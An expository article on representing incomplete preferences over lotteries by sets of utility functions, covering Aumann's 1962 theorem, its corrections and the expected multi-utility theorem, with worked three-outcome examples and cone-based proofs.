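# Representing Incomplete Preferences by Sets of Utility Functions

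## What does it mean for preferences to have gaps?

Decision theory describes an agent, such as a person, committee or machine, by its preferences, which are judgments that one option is at least as good as another. Economists usually represent these preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher number on average. This works only if the agent can compare every pair of options. Real preferences often have gaps, which are pairs where the agent judges neither option to be at least as good as the other. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and economists have proved several theorems about agents with such gaps. Most of these theorems replace the single utility function with a set of functions, and count one option as at least as good as another exactly when its average is at least as high under every function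 in the set.

Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, describe a patient who has to choose between a treatment expected to add 20 years of life at 70% of full quality and one expected to add 15 years at 90%. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first and 13.5 for the second, so a patient who accepts this method ranks the first slightly higher. But a patient who has not settled how much length of life to trade for quality may have no ranking of the two treatments, and that is a gap in the patient's preferences.

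### Lotteries and axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The example used from here on has three outcomes: *worst*, *middle* and *best*. "The 50% lottery" gives best with probability 0.5 and worst otherwise, and "the 20% lottery" gives best with probability 0.2 and worst otherwise. Getting middle for certain is also a lottery, with probability 1 on middle.

The notation p ≽ q means that p is at least as good as q. If only p ≽ q holds, p is strictly better, and if only q ≽ p holds, q is strictly better. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between p and q. If neither holds, p and q are incomparable.

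The relation ≽ is a preorder when every lottery is at least as good as itself (reflexivity) and when p ≽ q and q ≽ r together imply p ≽ r (transitivity). By transitivity, an agent who considers middle at least as good as the 20% lottery, and the 20% lottery at least as good as worst, must consider middle at least as good as worst. Few people dispute this requirement. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the statistician Leonard Savage reported that whenever he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did when he found a contradiction among his beliefs, and that when he reconsidered, he no longer held at least one of the three preferences.

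Completeness is the further axiom that, for any two lotteries p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p, or both. It rules out incomparability by assumption. The patient above violates completeness but can still satisfy every condition in the previous paragraph.

Under independence, for any lotteries p, q and r and any weight α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r. Suppose an agent prefers middle to the 20% lottery, and a coin toss will give it best on tails and whichever option it picked beforehand on heads. It should still pick middle, because its pick makes no difference on tails. The rejected alternative, a coin toss between the 20% lottery and best, is equivalent to a 60% lottery. The axiom is appealing because only one branch of a lottery ever happens. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas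 (2021) point out that it works badly for literal mixtures, such as coffee, milk and sugar. Few people's tastes in these obey it, because the ingredients end up in the same cup.

Continuity requires that a weak preference that holds along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit, though its exact form differs from theorem to theorem. For finitely many outcomes, Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, requires that for any lotteries p, q, r and s, the set of weights α at which αp + (1−α)q ≽ αr + (1−α)s is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary points. An agent violates this condition if it prefers best to middle but prefers middle to any lottery between best and worst that has a chance of worst, however small. For this agent, middle is at least as good as a lottery that gives best with probability α and worst otherwise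 for every α below 1, but not for α = 1, so the set of weights excludes its boundary point 1.

### What completeness buys

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s. A preorder on lotteries satisfies completeness, independence and continuity if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q. The function is unique up to scale and zero point, meaning that the functions representing the same preferences are exactly those of the form a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. For example, utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the worst, middle and best outcomes represent the same preferences as 10, 20 and 30.

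The proof needs completeness to find the utility of middle. Suppose the agent prefers best to worst and ranks middle somewhere between. The set of chances α for which the α lottery is at least as good as middle contains 1, and the set for which middle is at least as good as the α lottery contains 0. By continuity, both sets are closed. By completeness, every α from 0 to 1 belongs to at least one of them. An interval cannot be split into two non-empty closed sets with no point in common, so some α lies in both. At that α the agent is indifferent between the lottery and middle, and α is the utility of middle. Independence then lets one replace middle with its equivalent lottery wherever it appears, which reduces every lottery on the three outcomes to some chance of best.

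Without completeness, the two sets need not meet. The first might run from 0.7 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.3, and no number between them could serve as the utility of middle.

### Unranked or equally good?

The usual argument against treating unranked options as ties is Joseph Raz's example of two careers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out. Someone could become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it better than the musical one. To most people it doesn't seem to.

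The inference needs only transitivity. Let A be the legal career, A+ its improved version and B the musical career, and suppose A and B are equally good. Then A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, so A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then together with A ≽ B it would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the assumption that A+ is strictly better than A. So A+ is strictly better than B. Anyone who denies this must also deny that A and B are equally good.

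Savage described a similar test. If a person is truly indifferent between two acts, he wrote, then adding an arbitrarily small bonus to either should make the person choose that act. He was not satisfied with this as a definition, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus for this person. R. Duncan Luce, a founder of mathematical psychology, published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Ruth Chang later named it the small-improvement argument.

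Savage's "arbitrarily small" matters because a larger improvement could tip the balance between options that weren't equal, by carrying one of them out of the gap. Karni and Vierø avoid the problem of size by defining two options as indifferent when everything strictly preferred to one is strictly preferred to the other. If neither option is strictly preferred and this condition fails, the two are noncomparable.

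One objection to the argument is that one career may be better without our knowing which. This is a fair worry about value, but it has less force against preferences, since not knowing which career is better is itself an ordinary reason for not preferring either. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate. If it is neither true nor false that the improved legal career is better than the musical one, the argument lacks a premise. That objection is harder to dismiss, and it threatens the claim that a gap is a definite fact rather than a vague ranking. Chang accepts the argument but concludes that the careers stand in a fourth positive relation, being "on a par". Her proposal changes little in the formal theory, because neither of two options on a par is at least as good as the other, and the relation ≽ cannot represent any finer distinction.

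### A gap with numbers

Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy independence, and the agent ranks middle above the 20% lottery and below the 80% lottery but finds it incomparable with both the 50% and 55% lotteries.

The agent must prefer best to worst, though this is not one of the four verdicts. By transitivity, the 80% lottery beats the 20% lottery. Both contain a 20% chance of best and a 20% chance of worst, and they differ only in the remaining 60%, which goes to best in one and to worst in the other. Independence lets us remove the common part, so best beats worst. Independence then implies that the 55% lottery beats the 50% lottery, because they differ only in a 5% chance that goes to best in one and to worst in the other. Since the 55% lottery is better than the 50% lottery but still does not beat middle, middle and the 50% lottery are not equally good.

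No single utility function represents these preferences. Suppose one did. Since best beats worst, we can rescale the function so that worst gets 0, best gets 1, and middle gets some number x. The 50% lottery then has expected utility 0.5. Either x is at least 0.5 or 0.5 is at least x, so the function ranks middle against the lottery, a pair the agent leaves unranked.

Neither of the two obvious repairs works. The first is to read equal scores as "no ranking", but then x would have to be both 0.5, to match the first gap, and 0.55, to match the second. The other is to set x at 0.5 and treat options as unranked whenever their scores differ by less than 0.2. This matches all four verdicts, but it also leaves the 50% and 55% lotteries unranked against each other, and independence has just shown that the agent ranks them. Any such margin leaves options with nearby scores unranked, but this agent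 can rank any two different chances of best against worst and is undecided only about where middle belongs.

So put the indecision there. Let U contain one utility function for every x from 0.3 to 0.7, each giving worst 0, middle x and best 1, and define

p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under u. This is an expected multi-utility representation. The 20% lottery scores 0.2 under every function in U, and middle never scores less than 0.3, so middle is better. The 80% lottery scores 0.8, above anything middle can reach. Against 0.5 and 0.55, middle does better under some functions and worse under others, which leaves both pairs unranked. (The four verdicts alone don't fix the ends of the range. Running x from 0.25 to 0.75 would match them as well; 0.3 and 0.7 are a further stipulation about where this agent's gap stops.)

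Leonetti interprets the formula as unanimity among a family of agents, each with complete preferences. The agents may be actual people, as when a public body ranks policies only if nobody affected would object to the ranking. They may also represent different ways one person could weigh several criteria. A car buyer considering price, fuel efficiency, safety and style can be sure that one car beats another on every weighting worth considering, but unsure how to rank other pairs.

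The utility functions can unanimously rank two lotteries even when the lotteries' ranges of scores overlap, so an agent can be quite unsure what two options are worth and still have no doubt which is better. Suppose p gives middle with probability 0.6 and otherwise worst, while q gives middle with probability 0.5, best with probability 0.02 and otherwise worst. The score of p is 0.6x, which ranges from 0.18 to 0.42, and the score of q is 0.5x + 0.02, which ranges from 0.17 to 0.37. These ranges overlap almost entirely, but p is strictly better because each function applies the same x to both lotteries, and the difference, 0.1x − 0.02, is at least 0.01 whatever x is.

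Karni and Vierø measure how incomplete an agent's preferences are by the width of a gap. For a lottery over sums of money, the width is the distance between the lowest and highest sure amounts that the agent cannot rank against the lottery. The analogue here is the range of winning chances that the agent cannot rank against middle, and its width is 0.4. For an agent with complete preferences, the width is zero.

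### Early doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness in their theorem but had little confidence in it. In the 1953 edition of their book, as McCarthy and colleagues quote them, they called it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that includes the axiom is appropriate or even convenient. They also mentioned that incomplete preferences might be described by several numbers at once, but they did not develop the idea.

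Savage considered the same step and advised against it. Weakening his first postulate, which combines completeness with transitivity, could admit incomparable acts and give expression to feelings of indecision. But he conjectured that this "would prove a blind alley", and that the theory would lose much of its power for little or no gain in realism. Part of the background is his view that preference should show itself in decisions and never rest on introspection. A person forced to decide between two acts will choose one of them, so a single forced choice looks the same whether it comes from a preference or from a gap. Savage added, however, that only an enthusiastic exploration could shed real light on the matter.

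The mathematician Robert Aumann made the first systematic study of incomplete preferences in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), which set out to rebuild von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without assuming completeness. He objected to the assumption more strongly than they had. In a passage that Karni and Vierø quote, he conceded that all the axioms of utility theory are inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but singled out completeness as "hard to accept" even as a norm. Whether he was right about the norm is still disputed. He also found that a single utility function can still respect every preference the agent has, although the way it ranks options the agent does not compare does not reflect the agent's preferences.

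## What did Aumann prove in 1962?

Aumann illustrated incomplete preferences with hot drinks. Someone who likes tea best, cocoa second and coffee least may prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 25% chance of tea and a 75% chance of coffee, and prefer the lottery when those odds are swapped, yet refuse to name the odds at which cocoa and the lottery are equally good. Aumann rejected completeness as a norm because some comparisons concern situations the person will never face, and others are too complex to judge honestly.

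If such a person prefers one option to another, Aumann's single utility function assigns the preferred option a higher expected utility, but an option can have a higher expected utility without being preferred.

### The axioms

Aumann kept reflexivity, transitivity and independence, and added a weak form of continuity. It is called an Archimedean condition, after the principle that no positive quantity is infinitely larger than another. Write p ≻ q when p is strictly better than q. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, restates the condition in essentially these terms:

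If p ≻ q, then for every lottery r there is a weight α strictly between 0 and 1 such that αr + (1−α)q is not strictly better than p.

If r is very good, mixing a lot of it into q may produce something better than p. The condition requires only that mixing in a small enough amount does not.

The agent that broke Leonetti's continuity condition by caring first about avoiding worst also breaks this one if it compares chances of best only when the chances of worst are equal. It prefers a coin toss between best and worst to a coin toss between middle and worst. But if we mix a 1% chance of best into the second toss, the chance of worst falls from 50% to 49.5%, and the agent prefers the mixture to the first toss. Even a one-in-a-million chance of best reverses the preference. No utility function can represent these preferences, because middle would need a utility at least as high as that of every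 gamble between best and worst, however likely best is, and yet lower than that of best itself.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's Archimedean axiom is more demanding. Part of it requires that whenever p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r, with a positive weight on r, is strictly better than q. The agent whose utility for middle runs from 0.3 to 0.7 violates this requirement. Middle scores at least 0.3 under every function in the set and more than 0.3 under all but one, so this agent strictly prefers middle to the 30% lottery, and the 30% lottery to worst. But a 99% chance of middle with a 1% chance of worst scores 0.99x, which is 0.297 when x is 0.3 and 0.693 when x is 0.7. The agent can't rank that mixture against the 30% lottery, and the same is true for any smaller positive chance of worst. So the older axiom would have excluded an agent with quite ordinary gaps in its preferences.

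Aumann also considered a stronger condition, which McCarthy and colleagues note he regarded as too strong for his purposes. Suppose αr + (1−α)q ≻ p for every positive α. The weaker condition then implies that p is not strictly better than q, while the stronger one implies that q is at least as good as p. For preferences that satisfy independence, the stronger condition is equivalent to the closed-set continuity that Leonetti uses.

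An agent might rank middle above every lottery with less than a 30% chance of best, but leave middle and the 30% lottery unranked relative to each other. Mixing any chance of best into middle makes it better than the 30% lottery, so the stronger condition requires this agent to rank middle at least as high as the 30% lottery. Aumann's condition requires only that the agent not prefer the 30% lottery to middle, so this agent satisfies it.

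### The theorem and why it holds

The existence result is Theorem A in the 1962 paper. For finitely many outcomes, any preferences that satisfy these axioms have at least one utility function u such that

if p ≻ q, then E_p[u] > E_q[u], and if the agent is indifferent between p and q, then E_p[u] = E_q[u].

A function that meets both clauses is an Aumann utility. Neither clause covers unranked pairs, and on those the function may do anything.

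The proof is easiest to see geometrically, using a construction that McCarthy and colleagues take from Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells. With three outcomes, the pair (m, b) describes a switch from one lottery to another, where m is the change in the chance of middle and b is the change in the chance of best. Two numbers are enough because the changes in the three chances sum to zero. Switching from the 30% lottery to middle is (1, −0.3), and switching from middle to the 70% lottery is (−1, 0.7).

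By independence, whether a switch is an improvement depends only on this pair. If a switch is an improvement, so is the same switch from any other starting lottery, and so is a larger or smaller switch in the same direction. The sum of two improvements is also an improvement. The switches to something at least as good therefore form a wedge with its point at (0, 0), called the preference cone. For the agent whose x runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the edges of the wedge are the two switches just described.

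A utility function that assigns 0 to the worst outcome, x to the middle one and 1 to the best gives a switch a score of xm + b. The switches that score zero form a straight line through (0, 0). For this agent, finding an Aumann utility therefore means finding such a line that touches the wedge only at its tip, (0, 0). With four outcomes the line becomes a plane, and with more than four it becomes a hyperplane.

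Such a line does not always exist. For the agent who cares first about avoiding worst, the improvements fill a half-plane and one half of its boundary line. Only the boundary line keeps them all on one side, but it contains the switch from middle to best, which is itself an improvement. Aumann's condition excludes this case.

In general, for any strict improvement v, Aumann's condition implies that the reverse switch, −v, is neither a strict improvement nor a limit of strict improvements. If −v were a limit, adding an arbitrarily small amount of something good would turn it into an improvement, which the condition forbids. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result of convex geometry, there is then a utility function that gives every strict improvement a score of at least zero and v a score above zero.

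That function may still score some other strict improvement at exactly zero, so the proof has to combine several functions. With n outcomes, at most n of the chosen functions are needed to generate all the others as weighted sums, where the weights may be negative. If the sum of these functions scored some strict improvement w at zero, then each of them would score w at zero, since none scores it below zero, and so would every weighted sum of them. But the function chosen for w is one such weighted sum, and it scores w above zero. So the sum gives every strict improvement a positive score.

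A switch i that the agent is indifferent about must score exactly zero. If v is a strict improvement, so is v + ti for every number t, positive or negative. If i had a nonzero score, v + ti would score below zero for some t, but strict improvements must have positive scores.

For the three-outcome agent, the functions with x = 0.3 and x = 0.7 are each zero on a different edge of the wedge. Their sum assigns 0 to the worst outcome, 1 to the middle and 2 to the best. Halving these values gives the function with x = 0.5, which is positive on both edges.

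### Which values of x work

Any switch in this agent's preference cone is some amount s of the switch from the 30% lottery to middle plus some amount t of the switch from middle to the 70% lottery, with s and t at least zero. Its score is

s(x − 0.3) + t(0.7 − x).

If x lies strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, the score is positive unless s and t are both zero, in which case nothing has changed. So every such x gives an Aumann utility.

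The end point x = 0.3 does not work, because middle and the 30% lottery then both score 0.3, although the agent strictly prefers middle. Likewise, x = 0.7 ties middle with the 70% lottery, which the agent strictly prefers to middle. Values outside this range reverse a preference. For example, x = 0.2 puts the 30% lottery above middle. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Jay Kadane, whose theory also covers unsettled beliefs, later used "almost agreeing" for utilities like x = 0.3, which may turn a strict preference into a tie but never reverse one.

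So the two end points belong to the set U that represents the agent's preferences, but neither is an Aumann utility.

### What one function leaves out

Suppose someone learns only that x = 0.5 is an Aumann utility for an agent. This function assigns 0.5 to middle and 0.4 to the 40% lottery. An agent whose x ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 leaves that pair unranked. An agent whose x ranges only from 0.45 to 0.55 strictly prefers middle, and so does an agent with complete preferences and a utility of exactly 0.5. Since x = 0.5 is an Aumann utility for all three agents, it is impossible to infer from it which pairs an agent leaves unranked.

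In the extreme case, an agent might find every lottery incomparable with every other. This agent has no strict preferences and no indifferences between different lotteries, so every utility function is an Aumann utility for the agent.

If Aumann's function u gives p a higher score than q, the agent either prefers p or does not rank the two. If the scores are equal, the agent is either indifferent between them or does not rank them. Choosing a different u would not remove this ambiguity, because any single function ranks every pair. Identifying the unranked pairs requires the set of functions in the two-way theorem.

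Although an Aumann utility agrees with the preferences in only one direction, anyone who maximises it chooses an option that no available alternative beats. Suppose p has the highest expected utility among the available options under some Aumann utility. If an available q were strictly better than p, q would have a higher expected utility, which contradicts the supposition. With finitely many outcomes, such an unbeaten option exists even in an infinite menu, provided the menu contains its limit points, because expected utility then reaches a maximum on it.

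From a menu of middle, the 40% lottery and the 30% lottery, maximising with x = 0.5 selects middle and maximising with x = 0.35 selects the 40% lottery. The agent prefers neither of these to the other but prefers both to the 30% lottery, so no Aumann utility selects the 30% lottery. The strict inequality in the definition rules out x = 0.3. With that value, someone offered only middle and the 30% lottery would see a tie and might take the lottery, which is strictly worse.

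The choice between middle and the 40% lottery depends entirely on the value chosen for x. The agent's preferences don't favour 0.5 over 0.35, so choosing middle by maximising utility with x = 0.5 is not evidence that the agent preferred middle to the lottery.

### Infinite values and infinitely many outcomes

Herzberg uses Theorem A to handle agents who violate the Archimedean condition because they value some outcomes infinitely more than others, as in Pascal's wager. Herzberg adds a fourth outcome, salvation, such that any positive chance of it beats any lottery without it. Herzberg imposes the Archimedean condition only on lotteries over the ordinary outcomes and uses Aumann's function u for those. A lottery with chance c of salvation then gets two numbers, c and (1−c) times the expected utility of the rest. One compares the chances of salvation first, and the second number only when those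 chances are equal.

The agreement is still one-way, because the pairs can rank lotteries that the agent does not. If x is 0.6, a 10% chance of salvation with middle otherwise gets the pair (0.1, 0.54), and the same chance of salvation with the 50% lottery otherwise gets (0.1, 0.45). The pairs rank the first lottery higher, but the agent does not rank the two, because it cannot rank middle against the 50% lottery.

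Infinitely many outcomes cause a different difficulty. Yakar Kannai addressed it in *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces* (1963). Herzberg recommends Kannai's theory, which extends to infinite dimensions, for cases where the options form a whole vector space. How far the existence of a utility extends depends on whether the outcomes are countable, meaning that one can list them as first, second, third and so on.

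Suppose there are countably many outcomes and each lottery involves only finitely many of them. McCarthy and colleagues show that the stronger of the two continuity conditions then guarantees an Aumann utility. Under that condition, a countable list of functions u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on represents the preferences exactly. Adding these functions, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total finite at every outcome, gives an Aumann utility, because a strictly better lottery has at least as high an expected value under every function and a higher one under at least one.

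With uncountably many outcomes this can fail. Aumann showed that his condition is not sufficient there, and McCarthy and colleagues strengthen the result with an example in which a set of utility functions represents the preferences exactly. In one version of their example, the outcomes form an uncountable descending sequence, built from an uncountable ordinal, in which each outcome is immediately followed by a slightly worse one. One lottery is at least as good as another when, for every position in the sequence, it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome at that position or earlier.

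A single function that respected these preferences would have to give each outcome a higher number than its successor, leaving an interval between the two numbers. The intervals for different outcomes would not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there would be uncountably many intervals, and there are only countably many fractions. Therefore no single function can respect these preferences, although a set of functions represents them exactly.

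### The corrections

In January 1964 Aumann published a correction in *Econometrica*, where the original paper had appeared. Theorem B, one of the paper's further results, was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if one replaces the Archimedean condition with either of two stronger forms from the 1962 paper. Theorem C needed a corresponding change.

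The three-outcome agent is an example of the finite case. If a switch scores zero or more under the functions at both x = 0.3 and x = 0.7, it also does under every function between them, because xm + b changes linearly with x. Those two functions are therefore enough to determine the agent's preferences.

The 1964 correction concerns Theorems B and C, and Herzberg still relied on Theorem A in 2009. Another corrigendum followed in 2019, which the Econometric Society describes on its *Online Comments* page as correcting "a minor error". For finitely many outcomes, the existence theorem holds regardless of any errors in the 1962 paper, because the cone argument derives it directly from the axioms.

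## When does a set of utility functions match the preferences exactly?

Aumann's single function cannot show which pairs an agent leaves unranked, but a set of functions can, because different functions in the set can rank those pairs differently. *Multiperson Utility* (Shapley and Baucells, 1998) proves that some set of functions matches the preferences exactly for lotteries over finitely many outcomes. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) extends this result to many infinite sets of outcomes.

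### The theorem

When there are finitely many outcomes, a relation ≽ on lotteries has an expected multi-utility representation if and only if it is reflexive and transitive and satisfies independence and continuity. Such a representation is a set U of utility functions such that p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Continuity here is the closed-set condition from section 1. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) point out in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* that these axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, with completeness weakened to reflexivity and continuity slightly strengthened.

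By the same formula, the agent strictly prefers p to q when no function gives p a lower score and at least one gives it a higher score. It is indifferent when every function gives the two the same score, and it leaves them unranked when one function gives p the higher score and another gives q the higher score. Welfare economists call this the Pareto rule when the functions belong to different people, and *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) compares the agent to a coalition that follows it. Under this rule, the set can include x = 0.3, which gives middle and the 30% lottery the same score, and the agent still strictly prefers middle because the other functions give it a higher score.

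Dubra and colleagues allow infinitely many outcomes, provided that they form a compact metric space. In such a space, any two outcomes have a distance between them, and every infinite sequence of outcomes has a subsequence that converges to an outcome in the space. The sums of money from $0 to $100 inclusive form a compact space, but they would not if $100 were excluded, because $99, $99.90, $99.99 and so on converge to $100.

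The theorem also needs a definition of convergence for lotteries. A sequence of lotteries converges to p when, for every continuous utility function u, the expected utilities of the lotteries converge to E_p[u]. For example, lotteries that pay $50.10, $50.01, $50.001 and so on for certain converge to the lottery that pays $50 for certain, although none of the lotteries in the sequence ever pays exactly $50. Continuity now requires that if p₁ ≽ q₁, p₂ ≽ q₂ and so on, and the two sequences converge to p and q, then p ≽ q. A preorder satisfies independence and this axiom if and only if some set of continuous utility functions represents it in the sense of the formula. When there are finitely many outcomes, every utility function is continuous, and the axiom is equivalent to the closed-set condition.

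### Why every set of functions obeys the axioms

One half of the theorem is quick to prove. Take any non-empty set of utility functions and let p ≽ q mean that p scores at least as high as q under all of them. Every lottery scores at least as high as itself, so the relation is reflexive. If p never scores below q, and q never scores below r, then p never scores below r, so the relation is also transitive.

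For independence, the score of a mixture is the same mixture of the scores. When one mixes p and q with a third lottery r, the difference between the two mixtures is

[αE_p[u] + (1−α)E_r[u]] − [αE_q[u] + (1−α)E_r[u]] = α(E_p[u] − E_q[u]).

Since α is positive, this has the same sign as the difference between p and q, under every function in the set.

The preferences satisfy continuity. For any function u in the set and any lotteries p, q, r and s, the score of αp + (1−α)q minus the score of αr + (1−α)s is linear in α, so the weights at which this difference is at least zero form a closed interval, possibly empty. The weights at which it is at least zero for every function are the intersection of these intervals, which is closed even if there are infinitely many of them. With infinitely many outcomes, continuity follows because a weak inequality between the terms of two converging sequences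 of numbers also holds between their limits.

So no set of utility functions, however large, can match an agent who breaks one of the axioms. For example, Section 1's rule of leaving options with nearby scores unranked violates independence, and the agent who cares first about avoiding the worst outcome violates continuity.

### From preferences to a cone

The harder half is to derive the functions from the preferences. The proof below extends section 2's preference cone to any finite number of outcomes.

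With n outcomes, a switch from q to p is the list p − q of n changes in chances, which sum to zero. For three outcomes, the pair (m, b) contains the same information. The score of a switch under u is the sum of each outcome's change in chance times its utility, which equals E_p[u] − E_q[u]. The preference cone K contains λ(p − q) for every λ > 0 and every p and q with p ≽ q.

Many different pairs of lotteries involve the same switch, or multiples of it. So it needs proof that K records the preferences faithfully, meaning that p ≽ q whenever p − q belongs to K. Suppose it does. Then p − q = λ(r − s) for some r ≽ s and some positive λ. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + λ gives

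(p + λs)/(1 + λ) = (q + λr)/(1 + λ).

Both sides are lotteries. The right-hand side mixes q with r, and independence makes it at least as good as the same mixture of q with s, because r ≽ s. So the left-hand side is also at least as good as that mixture:

(p + λs)/(1 + λ) ≽ (q + λs)/(1 + λ).

Both lotteries now contain s in the same proportion, so by independence we can remove it and conclude that p ≽ q. The proof uses independence in both directions, first to add a common part and then to remove one.

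K is also convex: it contains every mixture of its members. By definition it contains all positive multiples of its members, so it is enough to show that the sum of two members is a member. Suppose p ≽ q and r ≽ s, and take the switches λ(p − q) and μ(r − s). Their sum is λ + μ times the switch from (λq + μs)/(λ + μ) to (λp + μr)/(λ + μ). By independence, replacing q with p in the starting lottery, and then s with r, never makes it worse. By transitivity, the final lottery is at least as good as the starting one, so the sum belongs to K.

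### Why continuity closes the cone

So far the proof has used every axiom except continuity. Continuity ensures that K is closed, meaning that any limit of switches in K is also in K.

Without it, K can be missing part of its boundary. This happens for the agent in section 2, who prefers middle to every lottery below 30% but cannot rank it against the 30% lottery. The switches from the 29%, 29.9% and 29.99% lotteries to middle all belong to K, but their limit, the switch from the 30% lottery to middle, does not. No set of utility functions matches these preferences exactly, because any function that scores middle at least as high as every lottery below 30% also scores it at least as high as the 30% lottery.

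To prove that K is closed, let v be a limit of switches in K. Choose a switch w in the interior of K relative to the space that K spans. Such a w exists because K is convex and the space has finitely many dimensions. Every point on the line segment from w to v, except possibly v, then belongs to K.

Any sufficiently small list of changes that sums to zero is a switch between two lotteries, since one can apply it to the lottery that gives all outcomes equal chances. So for a large enough λ, we can write v = λ(p − q) and w = λ(r − s), with p, q, r and s all lotteries. A point on the line between them is

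αw + (1−α)v = λ([αr + (1−α)p] − [αs + (1−α)q]).

The vector α(r − s) + (1−α)(p − q) belongs to K for every α with 0 < α ≤ 1. Since K contains a difference x − y exactly when x ≽ y, αr + (1−α)p ≽ αs + (1−α)q for all these α. By the closed-set condition, the ranking also holds at α = 0, so p ≽ q and v belongs to K.

### Finding a function for each missing preference

If the agent does not consider p at least as good as q, the switch v = p − q lies outside K. The representation then needs a utility function that scores p below q and respects every preference the agent does have. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees that one exists, and it is easy to construct when the cone is closed.

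Let k be the point of K nearest to v, which exists because K is closed. Let u = k − v. Since u is a list of n numbers, one for each outcome, it can serve as a utility function. The score of a switch w under u is u·w.

Every switch w in K scores at least zero. For any positive t, the point k + tw also belongs to K, so it is no nearer to v than k is. In symbols, |u + tw|² ≥ |u|², which expands to

2t(u·w) + t²|w|² ≥ 0.

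Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves u·w ≥ 0.

The switch k scores exactly zero, because otherwise lengthening or shortening it slightly would give a point of K closer to v. Since v = k − u, the score of v is u·k − u·u = −|u|², which is negative because v is not in K. So u scores p below q and never reverses any of the agent's preferences.

Repeating this for every pair (p, q) for which p ≽ q fails gives the set U. No function in U scores p below q when p ≽ q, and when p ≽ q fails, the function built for that pair scores p below q. If the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, no such pair exists, and a constant function represents the preferences. U can also be the set of all functions that score every switch in K at zero or more. This larger set is a closed cone, called the dual cone of K.

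The construction gives the expected functions for the agent whose x runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The switch from the 50% lottery to middle is (1, −0.5). The nearest point in the cone, measured in the (m, b) plane, is about (1.055, −0.317), on the edge through (1, −0.3). Subtracting the switch from this point gives u, about (0.055, 0.183), so worst has utility 0, middle 0.055 and best 0.183. After rescaling so that best has utility 1, middle has utility 0.3 and the 50% lottery has 0.5, so the agent cannot rank middle at least as high as the lottery.

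The point on the other edge nearest to the opposite switch, (−1, 0.5), is about (−0.906, 0.634). The difference, about (0.094, 0.134), rescales to the utility function with x = 0.7, under which middle scores higher than the 50% lottery. Since neither ranking holds, the agent leaves the pair unranked.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is the special case in which the preferences are complete. If two functions in U ranked some pair of lotteries in opposite ways, the agent would leave that pair unranked, contrary to completeness. So any two non-constant functions in U must rank all lotteries alike, which makes them rescalings of each other, and a single function is enough to represent the preferences.

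The proof uses little about lotteries beyond the fact that they can be mixed and vary in finitely many dimensions. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026) applies the finite-dimensional theorem to plans that assign a possible quantum measurement result to each state of the world. The theorem gives a set of utility functions for these plans, but Duarte needs further assumptions to show that each function splits into a probability over states and a quantum state.

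### Two judgements that generate all the others

Suppose an agent with three outcomes has stated only that middle is at least as good as the 30% lottery and that the 70% lottery is at least as good as middle. The corresponding switches, (1, −0.3) and (−1, 0.7), are the edges of the wedge in section 2. What else do the axioms require the agent to accept?

The agent must accept every switch that combines some amount s of (1, −0.3) with some amount t of (−1, 0.7), where neither amount is negative. These switches already form a closed convex cone, so the axioms require nothing more. For a given switch (m, b), the amounts must satisfy m = s − t and b = −0.3s + 0.7t. Solving the two equations gives

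s = (0.7m + b)/0.4 and t = (0.3m + b)/0.4.

The numerators are the switch's scores under x = 0.7 and x = 0.3. So a switch follows from the two judgements exactly when both scores are zero or more. The amount of the 30% judgement depends on the score at x = 0.7 because the other judgement's switch, (−1, 0.7), scores zero there.

| Switch | (m, b) | Amount s of "30% lottery to middle" | Amount t of "middle to 70% lottery" | Does it follow? |
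|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | (0, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 20% lottery to middle | (1, −0.2) | 1.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Middle to 80% lottery | (−1, 0.8) | 0.25 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 50% lottery to middle | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| Middle to 50% lottery | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0.5 | No |

A negative amount would mean reversing a judgement. For example, to rank middle above the 50% lottery, the agent would have to regard middle as at least as good as the 70% lottery, a judgement it has not made.

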